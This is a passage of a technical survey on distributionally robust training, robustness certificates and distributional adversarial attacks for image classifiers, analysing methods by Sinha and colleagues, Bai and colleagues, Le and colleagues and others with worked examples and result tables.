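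The penalised form can even make the search harder. Staib and Jegelka note that no closed-form formula gives the $\lambda$ for a desired radius. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the penalty also depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so its gradient is typically zero for every other pixel. They expect a search with few steps to end far from the true worst case, which changes all the pixels. Their algorithm keeps the constraint, stores a separate budget for each training image, and adjusts these budgets during training.

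Even a perfect solution for finite $p$ would not necessarily beat adversarial training against a pointwise attack. By the inequality above, the distributional loss is an upper bound on the pointwise loss, so a network with a low distributional loss also has a low pointwise loss. But adversarial training minimises the pointwise loss directly, and on the training data, exactly minimising an upper bound cannot achieve a lower pointwise loss than exactly minimising the pointwise loss itself. DRO could do better only through imperfect optimisation or better performance on new data. When Staib and Jegelka tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training with an iterated pointwise attack had the lowest error under that kind of attack, ahead of their $p=2$ methods. They suggest that the DRO training may not have reached its optimum, or that it gave up some pointwise robustness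 to counter the stronger attacker.

One argument for better performance on new data assumes that the true distribution lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of the training set in Wasserstein distance. By the triangle inequality, a pointwise attack of radius $\varepsilon_2$ on new data then stays within $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ of the training set, so DRO training at that larger radius covers it. But $\varepsilon_1$ is large for photographs. Turning the true distribution into the training set means moving nearly every possible photograph onto a training photograph, and two different photographs usually differ by far more than 8/255 in at least one pixel. The guarantee would need a radius so large that a useful classifier probably could not meet it.

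The search in the dual formula becomes tractable if the loss is smooth and $\lambda$ is large enough. The penalty then outweighs the curvature of the loss, so the penalised objective around each image has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. Sinha and colleagues build their training method and its certificate on this case, which limits both to small perturbations.

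## Training with a transport penalty and certifying the result

Sinha and colleagues, who posted their method in 2017 and presented it at ICLR in 2018, fix the penalty λ before training, so they don't have to find the right value for a given radius. They write the penalty as $\gamma$ and measure after training which radius it corresponds to. For a smooth network and a large enough $\gamma$, the search for perturbations is reliable, and the same computation gives an upper bound on the loss under attack.

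### The training loop

The cost of moving an image is the squared Euclidean distance, and labels stay fixed as before. Training minimises the average surrogate loss, which is $\phi_\lambda$ from the dual formula with $\lambda=\gamma$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_P\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)\big],\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big\{L(f_\theta(x'),y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2\big\}.$$

The term for the whole transport budget, $\gamma\rho$, drops out because it does not depend on the weights $\theta$.

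For each image $x$, the program starts with $x'=x$ and takes 15 steps of gradient ascent in the direction

$$\nabla_{x'}L(f_\theta(x'),y)-2\gamma(x'-x).$$

The first term moves the image towards a higher loss, and the second pulls it back towards the original, more strongly the further it has moved. Without any projection, the image stops where the two terms balance, so images on which the loss is steeper move further. The program then updates $\theta$ with the gradient of the loss at $x'$, treating $x'$ as fixed. This gives the correct gradient of $\phi_\gamma$ because $x'$ maximises the penalised loss, so a small change in $x'$ has no first-order effect on that loss.

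In a simple TensorFlow implementation, the method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Other adversarial training with an iterated attack takes about as long, so the guarantee adds almost no time by comparison.

### Why a large penalty leaves only one peak

The guarantee depends on the shape of the penalised loss around each image. Write $J(x)$ for the loss at input $x$, with the label and weights fixed, and suppose that its gradient cannot change faster than some rate $S$:

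$$\|\nabla J(x)-\nabla J(x')\|_2\le S\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

$S$ is the smoothness constant of the loss. By Taylor's theorem, $J$ can rise above its tangent at any point $u$ by at most a parabola with curvature $S$:

$$J(x')\le J(u)+\langle\nabla J(u),x'-u\rangle+\tfrac S2\|x'-u\|_2^2 .$$

Sinha and colleagues assume that the transport cost $c$ has curvature of at least 1, so it lies above its own tangent by at least $\tfrac12\|x'-u\|_2^2$. Let $h(x')=J(x')-\gamma c(x',x)$ be the penalised loss. Multiplying the bound on the cost by $\gamma$ and subtracting it from the bound on $J$ gives

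$$h(x')\le h(u)+\langle\nabla h(u),x'-u\rangle-\tfrac{\gamma-S}{2}\|x'-u\|_2^2 .$$

If $\gamma>S$, the last term is negative, so $h$ curves downwards in every direction at every point and is therefore strongly concave. It has exactly one peak, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size approaches it at a geometric rate. If the transport cost is the squared distance, which has curvature 2, $\gamma>S/2$ is enough.

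Suppose that moving an input by $u$ along a line raises its loss by $u+2u^2$, so that $S=4$. With $\gamma=4$, the penalised rise is $u-2u^2$, which peaks at $u=0.25$. With $\gamma=10$, it is $u-8u^2$, which peaks at about $u=0.06$. With $\gamma=1$, it is $u+u^2$, which has no maximum. A strong penalty thus makes the search easy but keeps the perturbations small.

Networks with ReLU activations have no finite $S$, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at a corner. For example, if the loss is $\max(0,u)$, the input is $u=-0.1$ and $\gamma=2$, the gradient at the input is zero. Gradient ascent therefore stays there and returns a penalised loss of 0, although moving to $u=0.15$ would give $0.15-2\times0.25^2=0.025$. A larger $\gamma$ does not remove the problem, which still occurs for any input on the flat side within $1/(4\gamma)$ of the corner.

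Sinha and colleagues therefore use exponential linear units (ELUs), which leave a positive value $z$ unchanged and replace a negative one with $e^z-1$, so the two pieces meet without a corner. Even then, $S$ is hard to know for a deep network, so they suggest an approximate check that computes the second derivatives of the loss at each training image.

If the loss is smooth, the training loop provably approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the objective is zero, at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. This does not guarantee the best possible weights. Stopping the inner search slightly short of the maximum also adds an error that more training does not remove.

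The theory does not cover two kinds of attack. Training against larger perturbations needs a smaller $\gamma$, and once $\gamma$ is too small for strong concavity, the method is a heuristic like PGD. The theory also excludes the $\ell_\infty$ attacks used in most benchmarks, because the squared $\ell_\infty$ norm is not strongly convex. For these attacks, the paper proposes a heuristic that takes a gradient step and then limits every pixel's change to a common maximum. It resembles PGD with a radius that is recalculated at every step.

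### What the certificate bounds

Duality gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every value of $\gamma$, whether or not it is the best one. Sinha and colleagues turn this into a certificate for a trained network. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of $n$ training examples,

$$\sup_{W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)+e_n(t).$$

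$P$ is the true distribution of the data. The first two terms on the right come from the dual formula, and the sampling term $e_n(t)$ accounts for the difference between the training set and $P$. The bound holds for all weights, budgets and penalties at once, so one may choose them after seeing the data.

It is tightest at the budget that the training attack actually uses. Let $x_i'$ be the worst version of $x_i$ under the penalty, and let

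$$\hat\rho=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i'-x_i\|_2^2 .$$

The average surrogate loss equals the average loss at the moved images minus $\gamma\hat\rho$, so adding $\gamma\hat\rho$ gives the average loss at those images. The moved images form a distribution within the budget $\hat\rho$, so their average loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. By duality, it is also an upper bound. The certificate is therefore exact for the training set at this budget.

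At other budgets it is loose. The worst-case loss is a concave function of $\rho$, while the certificate for a fixed $\gamma$ is a straight line with slope $\gamma$ that touches the curve at $\hat\rho$. The example with a rise of $u+2u^2$ and $\gamma=4$ shows the gap, for a data set with one point:

| Budget $\rho$ | Worst rise in loss | Certified rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
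| 0.25 | 1.000 | 1.125 |

The budget $\rho$ is in squared units, so it corresponds to a radius of $\varepsilon=\sqrt\rho$. The peak in the example was at a distance of 0.25, which corresponds to a budget of $0.25^2=0.0625$. A certificate for $\rho=0.01$ covers a root-mean-square movement of 0.1. Mistaking $\rho$ for a radius makes small budgets look weaker than they are.

The sampling term is the main practical weakness. For a loss with limited slope, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ is the number of training examples. With a million weights and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this gives about 4 before constants. A classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so the full certificate would be too loose to be useful for such a network. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large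 for security-critical use, and they leave the sampling term out of their plots.

One can avoid it by certifying a particular test set instead of the population. For $m$ test images with known labels,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max_{\|x'-x_i\|_2^2\le\rho}L(f_\theta(x'),y_i)\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

This bounds the average loss under both a pointwise attack of radius $\sqrt\rho$ and the stronger distributional attack. The bound also limits the number of errors. A misclassified image has probability at most 1/2 on its correct class, so its cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If the certified average is 0.1, at most $0.1/0.69$, or about 14%, of the images can be wrong under attack. Any image could be among them, so the bound doesn't certify the label of any given image.

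All of this assumes that the program has found the highest peak for each image. If gradient ascent stops at a lower one, the computed surrogate is too small, and the supposed certificate may lie below the real worst case.

### The experiments

A small experiment with two-dimensional data shows the role of smoothness. Sinha and colleagues drew points from a Gaussian distribution, labelled them by whether they fell inside a circle, and removed those near its edge. They then trained networks with two small hidden layers. About 70% of the points were inside the circle, so a robust boundary should lie further out, where an attacker has difficulty pushing the larger class across it. Ordinary training and one-step adversarial training gave lopsided boundaries. Training with the transport penalty moved the boundary outwards and made it evenly round with ELUs, but with ReLUs the boundary kept irregularities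 that an attacker could use.

The main test used MNIST and a network with three convolutional layers and ELU activations. The penalty was 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, or about 0.37. The penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the condition for the guarantee failed for the other 2% even in this favourable setting. For a fair comparison, the rival methods, including PGD training, were trained at the radius $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$ that the penalty method had achieved. All methods classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly.

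Under PGD attacks in both the Euclidean and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the penalty method made the fewest errors. Its loss surface was also much flatter. For the same attack penalty, test images moved the least with this method, and the distances differed between training methods by orders of magnitude. The authors also perturbed digits until the networks misclassified them. With the penalty method, the perturbed digits consistently looked like the wrong digit to a person, which happened less often with the other methods.

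The advantage did not survive larger perturbations. The appendices repeat the comparison with a stronger training attack and with rivals trained in the $\ell_\infty$ norm:

| Training attack | Rivals' norm | Result for the penalty method |
|---|---|---|
| small | Euclidean | fewer errors under PGD in both norms |
| larger | Euclidean | differences less apparent |
| small | $\ell_\infty$ | about equal to the rivals |
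| larger | $\ell_\infty$ | better on clean images and under imperceptible attacks, worse under large ones |

In the second row, $\gamma$ was half its earlier value, and the penalised loss was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the images. In the last row, the method did worst against large $\ell_\infty$ attacks. This could be partly because training used Euclidean perturbations, but that mismatch is probably not the whole explanation, since similar trends appeared with the paper's $\ell_\infty$ heuristic.

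*Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), which uses a neural network to generate the worst distribution, found the same weakness when it compared its classifiers with the penalty method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks. The new method was slightly better in all cases but one for attack budgets below 0.2, and clearly better under larger attacks.

These results are also weaker evidence than they looked in 2018. The attacks used 15 PGD steps, and digits are an easy test. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) later attacked an MNIST model trained with the penalty method, allowing a Euclidean distance of 2. The attack succeeded on 12.2% of the images that the model had classified correctly. The testers then reduced the contrast of the test images by a tenth and shifted their brightness slightly. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.7% to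 98.4%, but the attack's success rate rose to 58.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the same change raised the success rate from 31.4% to 69.1%. These findings are consistent with the certificate, which bounds an average loss near the original data, but they show how little protection may carry over to images that a person would hardly distinguish from the training data. PGD-trained models failed in the same way, so the weakness is not specific to DRO.

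Sinha and colleagues had clearer success with an ordinary change of conditions. They trained a program to balance a pole on a moving cart, applying a penalised worst-case perturbation to each new state, and then altered the physics. With a heavier pole, the program lasted an average of 334 steps out of a possible 400, while one trained without the perturbations lasted 150. With stronger gravity, the averages were 398 and 190. The experiment included no attacker and no rival robust method, but the gains are large, and a change in physics is closer to the original purpose of DRO than adversarial examples are.

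### Certifying one input at a time

Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an input many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. No perturbation with Euclidean length below

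$$R=\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is about 0.32. As *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) explains, such a certificate rules out every attack within the radius, including ones that nobody has invented yet. (The title refers to a Wasserstein distance between two images, which measures how far brightness moves between pixels, and not to one between data sets.)

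This method works for any network, ReLU or not, because it needs only the network's predictions. It also applies to new, unlabelled images. It requires many classifications per image, and there is a small chance that the sampled votes produce a false certificate. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, object that the certificate guarantees only that the prediction won't change, which doesn't make it correct. The objection is fair for a single unlabelled image. On a labelled test set, however, one can count the images that are both correctly classified and certified at the required radius, which gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack. For an image classifier, this is usually more useful than a bound on average loss.

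Yang and colleagues combine the two approaches. Averaging a loss between 0 and $M$ over Gaussian noise gives it a smoothness constant of at most $2M/\sigma^2$, even for a ReLU network, whose original loss has corners. The concavity argument therefore applies again. Their training searches for an image $x'$ for which the average loss over several noisy copies, minus the transport penalty, is high.

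However, the theory does not cover their experiments. With their usual noise of $\sigma=0.1$ and a loss between 0 and 1, the stated condition requires $\gamma\ge200$, but they train with values between 0.25 and 5. On CIFAR-10 they report 66.93% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with Euclidean radius 0.92, against 50.43% for TRADES and 0.88% for PGD training. The last figure suggests a faulty baseline, since TRADES is a close relative of PGD training. It is also hard to believe that a model trained and tested at radius 1.53 was more robust (76.19%) than one trained and tested at 0.4 (73.37%). Random noise during classification makes gradient attacks less effective, so the attack may well have missed many adversarial examples. Their most useful finding is that adding noise only at test time gave almost no protection to a network trained without it.

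### How much the training sample matters

A network that resists attacks on its training images may still fail on new ones. Two papers from 2026 examine this gap without requiring the smooth loss of the original certificate. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, compare the best achievable worst-case loss on the population, $V$, with the best on $n$ training examples, $V_n$. For a loss between 0 and $B$ and any margin $s>0$, their theorem gives

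$$\Pr\big(|V-V_n|\ge 2D_n+s\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2s^2n}{B^2}\Big).$$

The term $D_n$ measures how varied the losses of the possible networks are, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ when that variety is limited. With $B=1$ and 50,000 images, the chance of exceeding $2D_n$ by 0.01 is below one in ten thousand. A second theorem shows that a network trained almost optimally on the sample is also almost optimal on the population.

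The loss must have a limited slope with respect to the input, but the slope may jump, which Sinha and colleagues do not allow, so ReLU networks qualify. The set of possible inputs must be convex, and every permitted move must have a limited transport cost. For any given accuracy, a finite number of networks must also be enough to approximate all the others. The result covers the hard ε-ball of adversarial training and softer versions in which the transport cost rises steadily outside the ball.

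The bounds of Birrell and Shen also improve on earlier ones at small radii, because they do not depend on the radius. One earlier bound for Wasserstein balls grew as the radius shrank, and others did not approach zero however much data there was. Judging by Birrell and Shen's bounds, robust training needs little more data than ordinary training. The hard ball adds nothing to the complexity of the problem, and a cost that rises as the $q$-th power of the distance outside the ball adds about as much as $q$ extra weights. Birrell and Shen prove a similar theorem for classification methods that also reweight the training examples, provided that every class has a positive probability.

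But $D_n$, like the sampling term in the older certificate, is likely to be too large to give a useful guarantee on accuracy when a network has far more weights than there are training images. The second theorem also needs a bound on the gap between the worst-case loss reached in training and the best possible one. PGD does not provide this bound because it can miss the worst perturbations.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, ask how the lowest achievable adversarial risk varies from one random sample to another. They replace neural networks with the set of all measurable classifiers, which may assign any probabilities to any input. The loss is the probability given to wrong classes. As in the penalty method, the attacker maximises this loss minus a transport cost. Let $R_n$ be the resulting optimal value on $n$ examples. Their first central limit theorem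 says that

$$\sqrt n\,\big(R_n-\mathbb E[R_n]\big)\ \longrightarrow\ \mathcal N\big(0,\operatorname{Var}[g(x,y)]\big).$$

The function $g$ solves the dual problem and reflects how much each labelled example contributes to the optimal value. The theorem requires this solution to be unique. It also requires a continuous, symmetric and strictly convex cost that eventually grows faster than distance, such as the squared distance. The cost must also satisfy a technical condition on its shape.

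The theorem centres $R_n$ on its own average over samples, which may differ from the population value. A second theorem removes this possible bias by adding noise to both the sample and the population and centring the result on the noisy population's value. It requires the noise to have a sufficiently smooth density and extreme inputs to be rare enough. In principle, the second theorem could give a confidence interval for the lowest achievable risk on noisy data. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness only for two classes, each with a density and a connected region of possible inputs, and only when the best attack leaves some of the data unmatched with the other class. For problems with more classes, such as CIFAR-10, uniqueness remains an assumption.

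The hard ε-ball does not satisfy the condition on the cost, and a three-point example shows why this is a problem. Three equally common classes sit at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the attacker may move each point by at most 1 in the $\ell_1$ norm. The attacker can bring all three to the origin, where no classifier can tell them apart, so the lowest risk is 2/3. If the third point starts slightly further left, however small the shift, the attacker can no longer make it coincide with either of the others. Only the first two classes can then be confused, and the lowest risk drops to 1/3. A quantity that jumps when the data barely change cannot, in general, follow a simple limit theorem.

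Birrell and Shen can include the hard ball because they limit the slope of the loss, so a tiny shift in a point changes the worst-case loss only slightly. Kim and Kwon allow classifiers whose output can jump between neighbouring points.

That freedom means that learning from data can require a very large sample. Kim and Kwon bound the excess adversarial risk of a classifier that is optimal on the sample by a constant times the 1-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population. In $d\ge3$ dimensions, the expected bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ for a sample of size $n$. For CIFAR-10, with $d=3{,}072$, halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images. If the data vary in fewer dimensions, that smaller number sets the rate. Even with 20 dimensions, the top of the range that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for the images of a class, halving the leading term of the bound would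 take about a million times as much data.

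## Distributional attacks and defences on image classifiers

A network trained against a Wasserstein ball should be tested against an attacker who can use the whole ball. In 2023, Bai and colleagues noted that even papers that used distributional attacks to motivate their training methods had tested the trained networks with pointwise attacks. They built a distributional attack for testing, a version of PGD that shares one perturbation budget across the whole test set.

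### Sharing one budget over a test set

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to image $i$ in its current, partly altered state $x_i^t$. One step of the attack is

$$x_i^{t+1}=\operatorname{proj}_\varepsilon\Big(x_i^t+\alpha\,h(g_i)\,\big(\|g_i\|_*/\Upsilon\big)^{q-1}\Big),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\|g_j\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The loss rises fastest in the direction $h(g_i)$, which is the sign of the gradient for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker and the gradient divided by its length for an $\ell_2$ attacker. The last factor sets the step size and measures the image's gradient relative to a typical gradient $\Upsilon$ for the test set. It comes from the first-order expansion of the worst-case loss, with $1/p+1/q=1$. When $p=2$, the step is proportional to the image's gradient norm.

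The projection then brings the whole test set back into the Wasserstein ball. In principle, this requires solving an optimal transport problem to match altered images with originals, which is slow, so Bai and colleagues pair each altered image with its own original. Let $D$ be the power mean, with exponent $p$, of the distances the images move, which the shared budget $\varepsilon$ limits. If $D$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the projection multiplies every perturbation by $\varepsilon/D$. For example, with $p=2$, $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $D=10/255$, every perturbation shrinks by a fifth.

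At $p=\infty$ the attack becomes ordinary PGD. It moves every image by a step of the same size and constrains each image separately, so the projection is the usual clipping to the $\varepsilon$-ball.

The choice of loss matters much more than it does for PGD. Under cross-entropy, an image that the network already gets wrong usually has a large gradient, while one that it classifies confidently has a small one. A pointwise attack loses nothing by this, because an image cannot pass on its unused budget. A distributional attack with cross-entropy, however, spends much of the shared budget on images that are already wrong. Bai and colleagues therefore use a rectified loss. If $z_y$ is the network's score for the correct class and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores, the loss is

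$$\mathrm{ReDLR}=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} & \text{if the image is classified correctly,}\\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a cat image with scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", the loss is $-2/4=-0.5$. It rises to 0 as the "dog" score catches up with the "cat" score. After that the gradient is zero and the attack stops changing the image. If a later projection shrinks the perturbation so much that the network classifies the image correctly again, the gradient becomes nonzero and the attack resumes.

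### How far accuracy falls

Bai and colleagues ran the attack for 50 steps with $p=2$ on CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The averages show the effect of the loss:

| Norm and radius | AutoAttack (pointwise) | Distributional, cross-entropy | Distributional, DLR | Distributional, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

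DLR is the same loss without the rectification. Every pointwise attack is also a permitted distributional attack at the same radius, so a good distributional attack can't leave accuracy higher than AutoAttack does. Three of the four attacks without the rectified loss leave it higher, so they missed perturbations that were available. With the rectified loss, accuracy falls below AutoAttack's by 12 points under $\ell_\infty$ and 14 points under $\ell_2$.

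The averages hide large differences between models. These are some of the results under $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255:

| Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack | Distributional, $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | generated | 93.26% | 70.69% | 55.17% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.11% | 59.34% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 20 million generated | 92.44% | 67.31% | 52.03% |
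| WideResNet-34-10, original TRADES (2019) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% | 40.05% |
| ResNet-18 (2022) | none | 85.71% | 52.48% | 37.84% |

The 2021 network is 4.6 points behind the larger 2023 network under AutoAttack but 4.2 points ahead under the distributional attack. Either the 2021 network's accuracy falls more slowly beyond 8/255, or the distributional attack works less well on it. Another listed model's accuracy dropped from 51.56% to 29.66%.

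Running these attacks took between 1 and 12 hours per model on a single graphics processor, so Bai and colleagues also derive an estimate that needs no iterated attack. Let $C$ be the average loss on correctly classified images and $W$ the average loss on misclassified ones. Each image that an attack flips has to climb from about $C$ to about $W$, so for a small radius

$$\text{accuracy lost}\ \le\ \frac{V(\varepsilon)-V(0)}{W-C}+o(\varepsilon),$$

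where $V(\varepsilon)$ is the worst expected loss in the ball. If $C=0.3$, $W=1.8$ and the attack can raise the average loss by 0.15, accuracy falls by at most about 10 points. The first-order expansion supplies $V(\varepsilon)$ from a single set of gradients. For a batch of 100 images on a WideResNet-28-10, the estimates took 0.55 seconds, against 401 seconds for AutoAttack.

For pointwise attacks at small radii, the estimate is good. On a WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra photographs, it gives a lower bound of 76.9% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255, where a 50-step PGD attack left 78.8%. At the standard 8/255, the linear approximation is no longer accurate, and some of the lower bounds exceed the accuracy that AutoAttack leaves. For distributional attacks, the estimate is erratic even at 1/255. Its figure for the share of clean accuracy that survives was about 2 points below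 the share measured under the attack for one model and 20 points below for another.

### Certificates and attacks on 2N points

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, use the larger 1-Wasserstein ball, which limits only the average distance that points move. If the loss never rises faster than $L$ per unit of distance, its expected value over this ball rises by at most $L\varepsilon$. Such certificates are often loose. For example, a loss on the real line might have slope 1 between $-1$ and 1 and slope 1/2 further out, with a single data point at 2. The steepest slope gives a certified rise of $\varepsilon$, but the attacker can only achieve $\varepsilon/2$, because moving the point towards the steep part lowers the loss.

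A ReLU network is linear within each of a finite number of regions, so each region has one fixed matrix $J_D$ of slopes from the input to the class scores. Le and colleagues take the largest of these matrices over all the regions that inputs can reach:

$$L=2^{1/s}\max_D\|J_D\|_{r\to s},\qquad \frac1r+\frac1s=1.$$

Here $r$ is the attacker's norm, and the factor $2^{1/s}$ converts a change in scores into a change in cross-entropy. They also prove a lower bound $l\varepsilon$ on the possible rise and give a condition under which $l=L$, which makes the certificate exact.

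The lower bound assumes unbounded inputs. Its proof moves a small part of one data point's probability mass very far in a direction along which the network stays linear at any distance. For a data set of $N$ points, the mass must move at least $N\varepsilon$. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and $\varepsilon=8/255$, that is about 314, whereas pixel values run from 0 to 1. The upper bound still holds for images, but the proof that it is tight does not apply to them. Finding the largest $J_D$ also requires searching the network's regions, and a large network has far too many to search. Le and colleagues illustrate the matching bounds on a classifier with two inputs, two classes and one hidden layer of eight units.

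The more practical Wasserstein Distributional Attack (WDA) turns $N$ images into a distribution on $2N$ points. For each image, a share $1-1/\kappa$ of the mass stays at the original and the remaining $1/\kappa$ moves to an altered version up to $\kappa\varepsilon$ away, so the average move is at most $\varepsilon$. With $\kappa=1$ this is a pointwise attack. With $\kappa=2$ the reported accuracy is the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy at radius $2\varepsilon$.

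The table compares WDA with AutoAttack and with two versions of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD that AutoAttack includes. APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy loss, and APGD-DLR uses the DLR loss. The training data for all four networks included generated images.

| Network and test | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | WDA, $\kappa=1$ | AutoAttack | WDA, $\kappa=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.68% | 76.15% | 74.31% | 74.05% | 73.71% | 65.25% |
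| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 92.44% | 70.24% | 68.24% | 67.60% | 67.31% | 60.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.16% | 84.52% | 83.89% | 83.71% | 83.68% | 76.31% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 72.58% | 44.09% | 39.66% | 39.12% | 38.77% | 43.61% |

At $\kappa=1$, where all the attacks are under the same limits, WDA is slightly stronger than both forms of APGD in 15 of the paper's 16 comparisons and weaker than AutoAttack in all 16. Adding it to A3, another ensemble of attacks, changed the results by less than 0.1 points. At $\kappa=2$ the attacker may change pixels by up to 16/255, so a lower score doesn't mean that AutoAttack missed anything within 8/255. Le and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the $\kappa=2$ column that existing tests significantly underestimate how vulnerable networks are. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset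 with 100 classes, the $\kappa=2$ attack is weaker than AutoAttack, because doubling the radius doesn't make up for leaving half the mass untouched.

WDA is also a weak distributional attack. A 1-Wasserstein ball contains the 2-Wasserstein ball of the same radius, so the best attack in it must be at least as strong as the attack by Bai and colleagues. But on the WideResNet-28-10 under $\ell_\infty$, WDA leaves 60.96% accuracy, while their attack leaves 52.03%. The pattern is the same on the other models common to both papers. WDA loses most of the benefit of a shared budget because it divides every image's mass in the same way, including images that are already misclassified and images whose predicted class the larger perturbation fails to change.

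The published figures show that both attacks fall short of the worst case. For this network, a $\kappa=2$ score of 60.96% and a clean accuracy of 92.44% imply an accuracy of 29.48% at 16/255. AutoAttack leaves 67.31% at 8/255, so about 25.1% of the images flip within 8/255 and another 37.8% flip between 8/255 and 16/255. Suppose the first group needs the full 8/255 and the second the full 16/255, which overstates the distances. With $p=1$, the moves may average 8/255. Flipping the first group uses 2.0 of those 8 units, and the other 6.0 are enough to move 37.4% of the images by 16. Accuracy falls to 29.9%, less than half of WDA's figure. With $p=2$, the limit is on the mean square, which is 64. The first group uses 16.1, the rest is enough for 18.7% of the images at 256 each, and accuracy falls to 48.6%. Most images need less than the assumed distance, so the true figure is probably well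 below that. The distributional robust accuracies published so far are therefore best read as loose upper bounds.

### Soft-ball training under AutoAttack

Bui and colleagues' soft-ball training lets some perturbations exceed $\varepsilon$ under a penalty that training adjusts. They test it only against pointwise attacks, so their results are evidence on whether a distributional method helps against the usual threat. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, with no added images. AWP is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

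| Network | Method | Clean, hard → soft | AutoAttack, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD training | 86.4% → 86.4% | 42.5% → 44.8% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 80.8% → 84.4% | 49.1% → 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 81.9% → 80.1% | 48.2% → 49.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD training | 84.93% → 84.60% | 52.12% → 52.98% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 85.70% → 84.93% | 53.82% → 54.45% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.57% → 85.51% | 53.91% → 54.40% |

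The soft ball does better in all six comparisons, so the gain holds under AutoAttack, but it is small. The ResNet-18 figures come from only 1,000 test images. If the hard and soft versions disagree on a tenth of the images, the standard error of the difference is about one point, so the gains for TRADES and MART could be due to chance. The WideResNet figures use all 10,000 test images, which reduces the standard error to about 0.3 points, but they do not include MART. The paper gives a single figure per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

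The largest gain, 2.3 points with the ResNet-18, was over the weakest baseline. Bui and colleagues used a version of PGD training that adds the loss on clean images, and it reached only 42.5%. For the WideResNet they dropped the clean term to match published results, and the gain shrank to 0.9 points. They claim that soft-ball PGD training brings an improvement of over 3% against every attack, but their AutoAttack figures for CIFAR-10 contradict this. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 and a radius of 0.01, the gains under AutoAttack were 2.6 points for PGD training, 1.1 for TRADES and 3.7 for MART, again on 1,000 images.

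To check whether the soft ball's larger perturbations explain the gain, Bui and colleagues also trained with larger hard balls. By the end of soft-ball training, about 78% of the pixel changes were slightly over $\varepsilon$, though none exceeded $1.1\varepsilon$. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, the ResNet-18 scored 46.0% after hard-ball training with the usual radius of 0.031, 46.7% with 0.034 and 44.9% with 0.037. It scored 48.9% after soft-ball training. Matching the average perturbation size therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. This is decent evidence that the soft ball's flexibility itself helps, but Bui and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with AutoAttack or with the stronger baseline.

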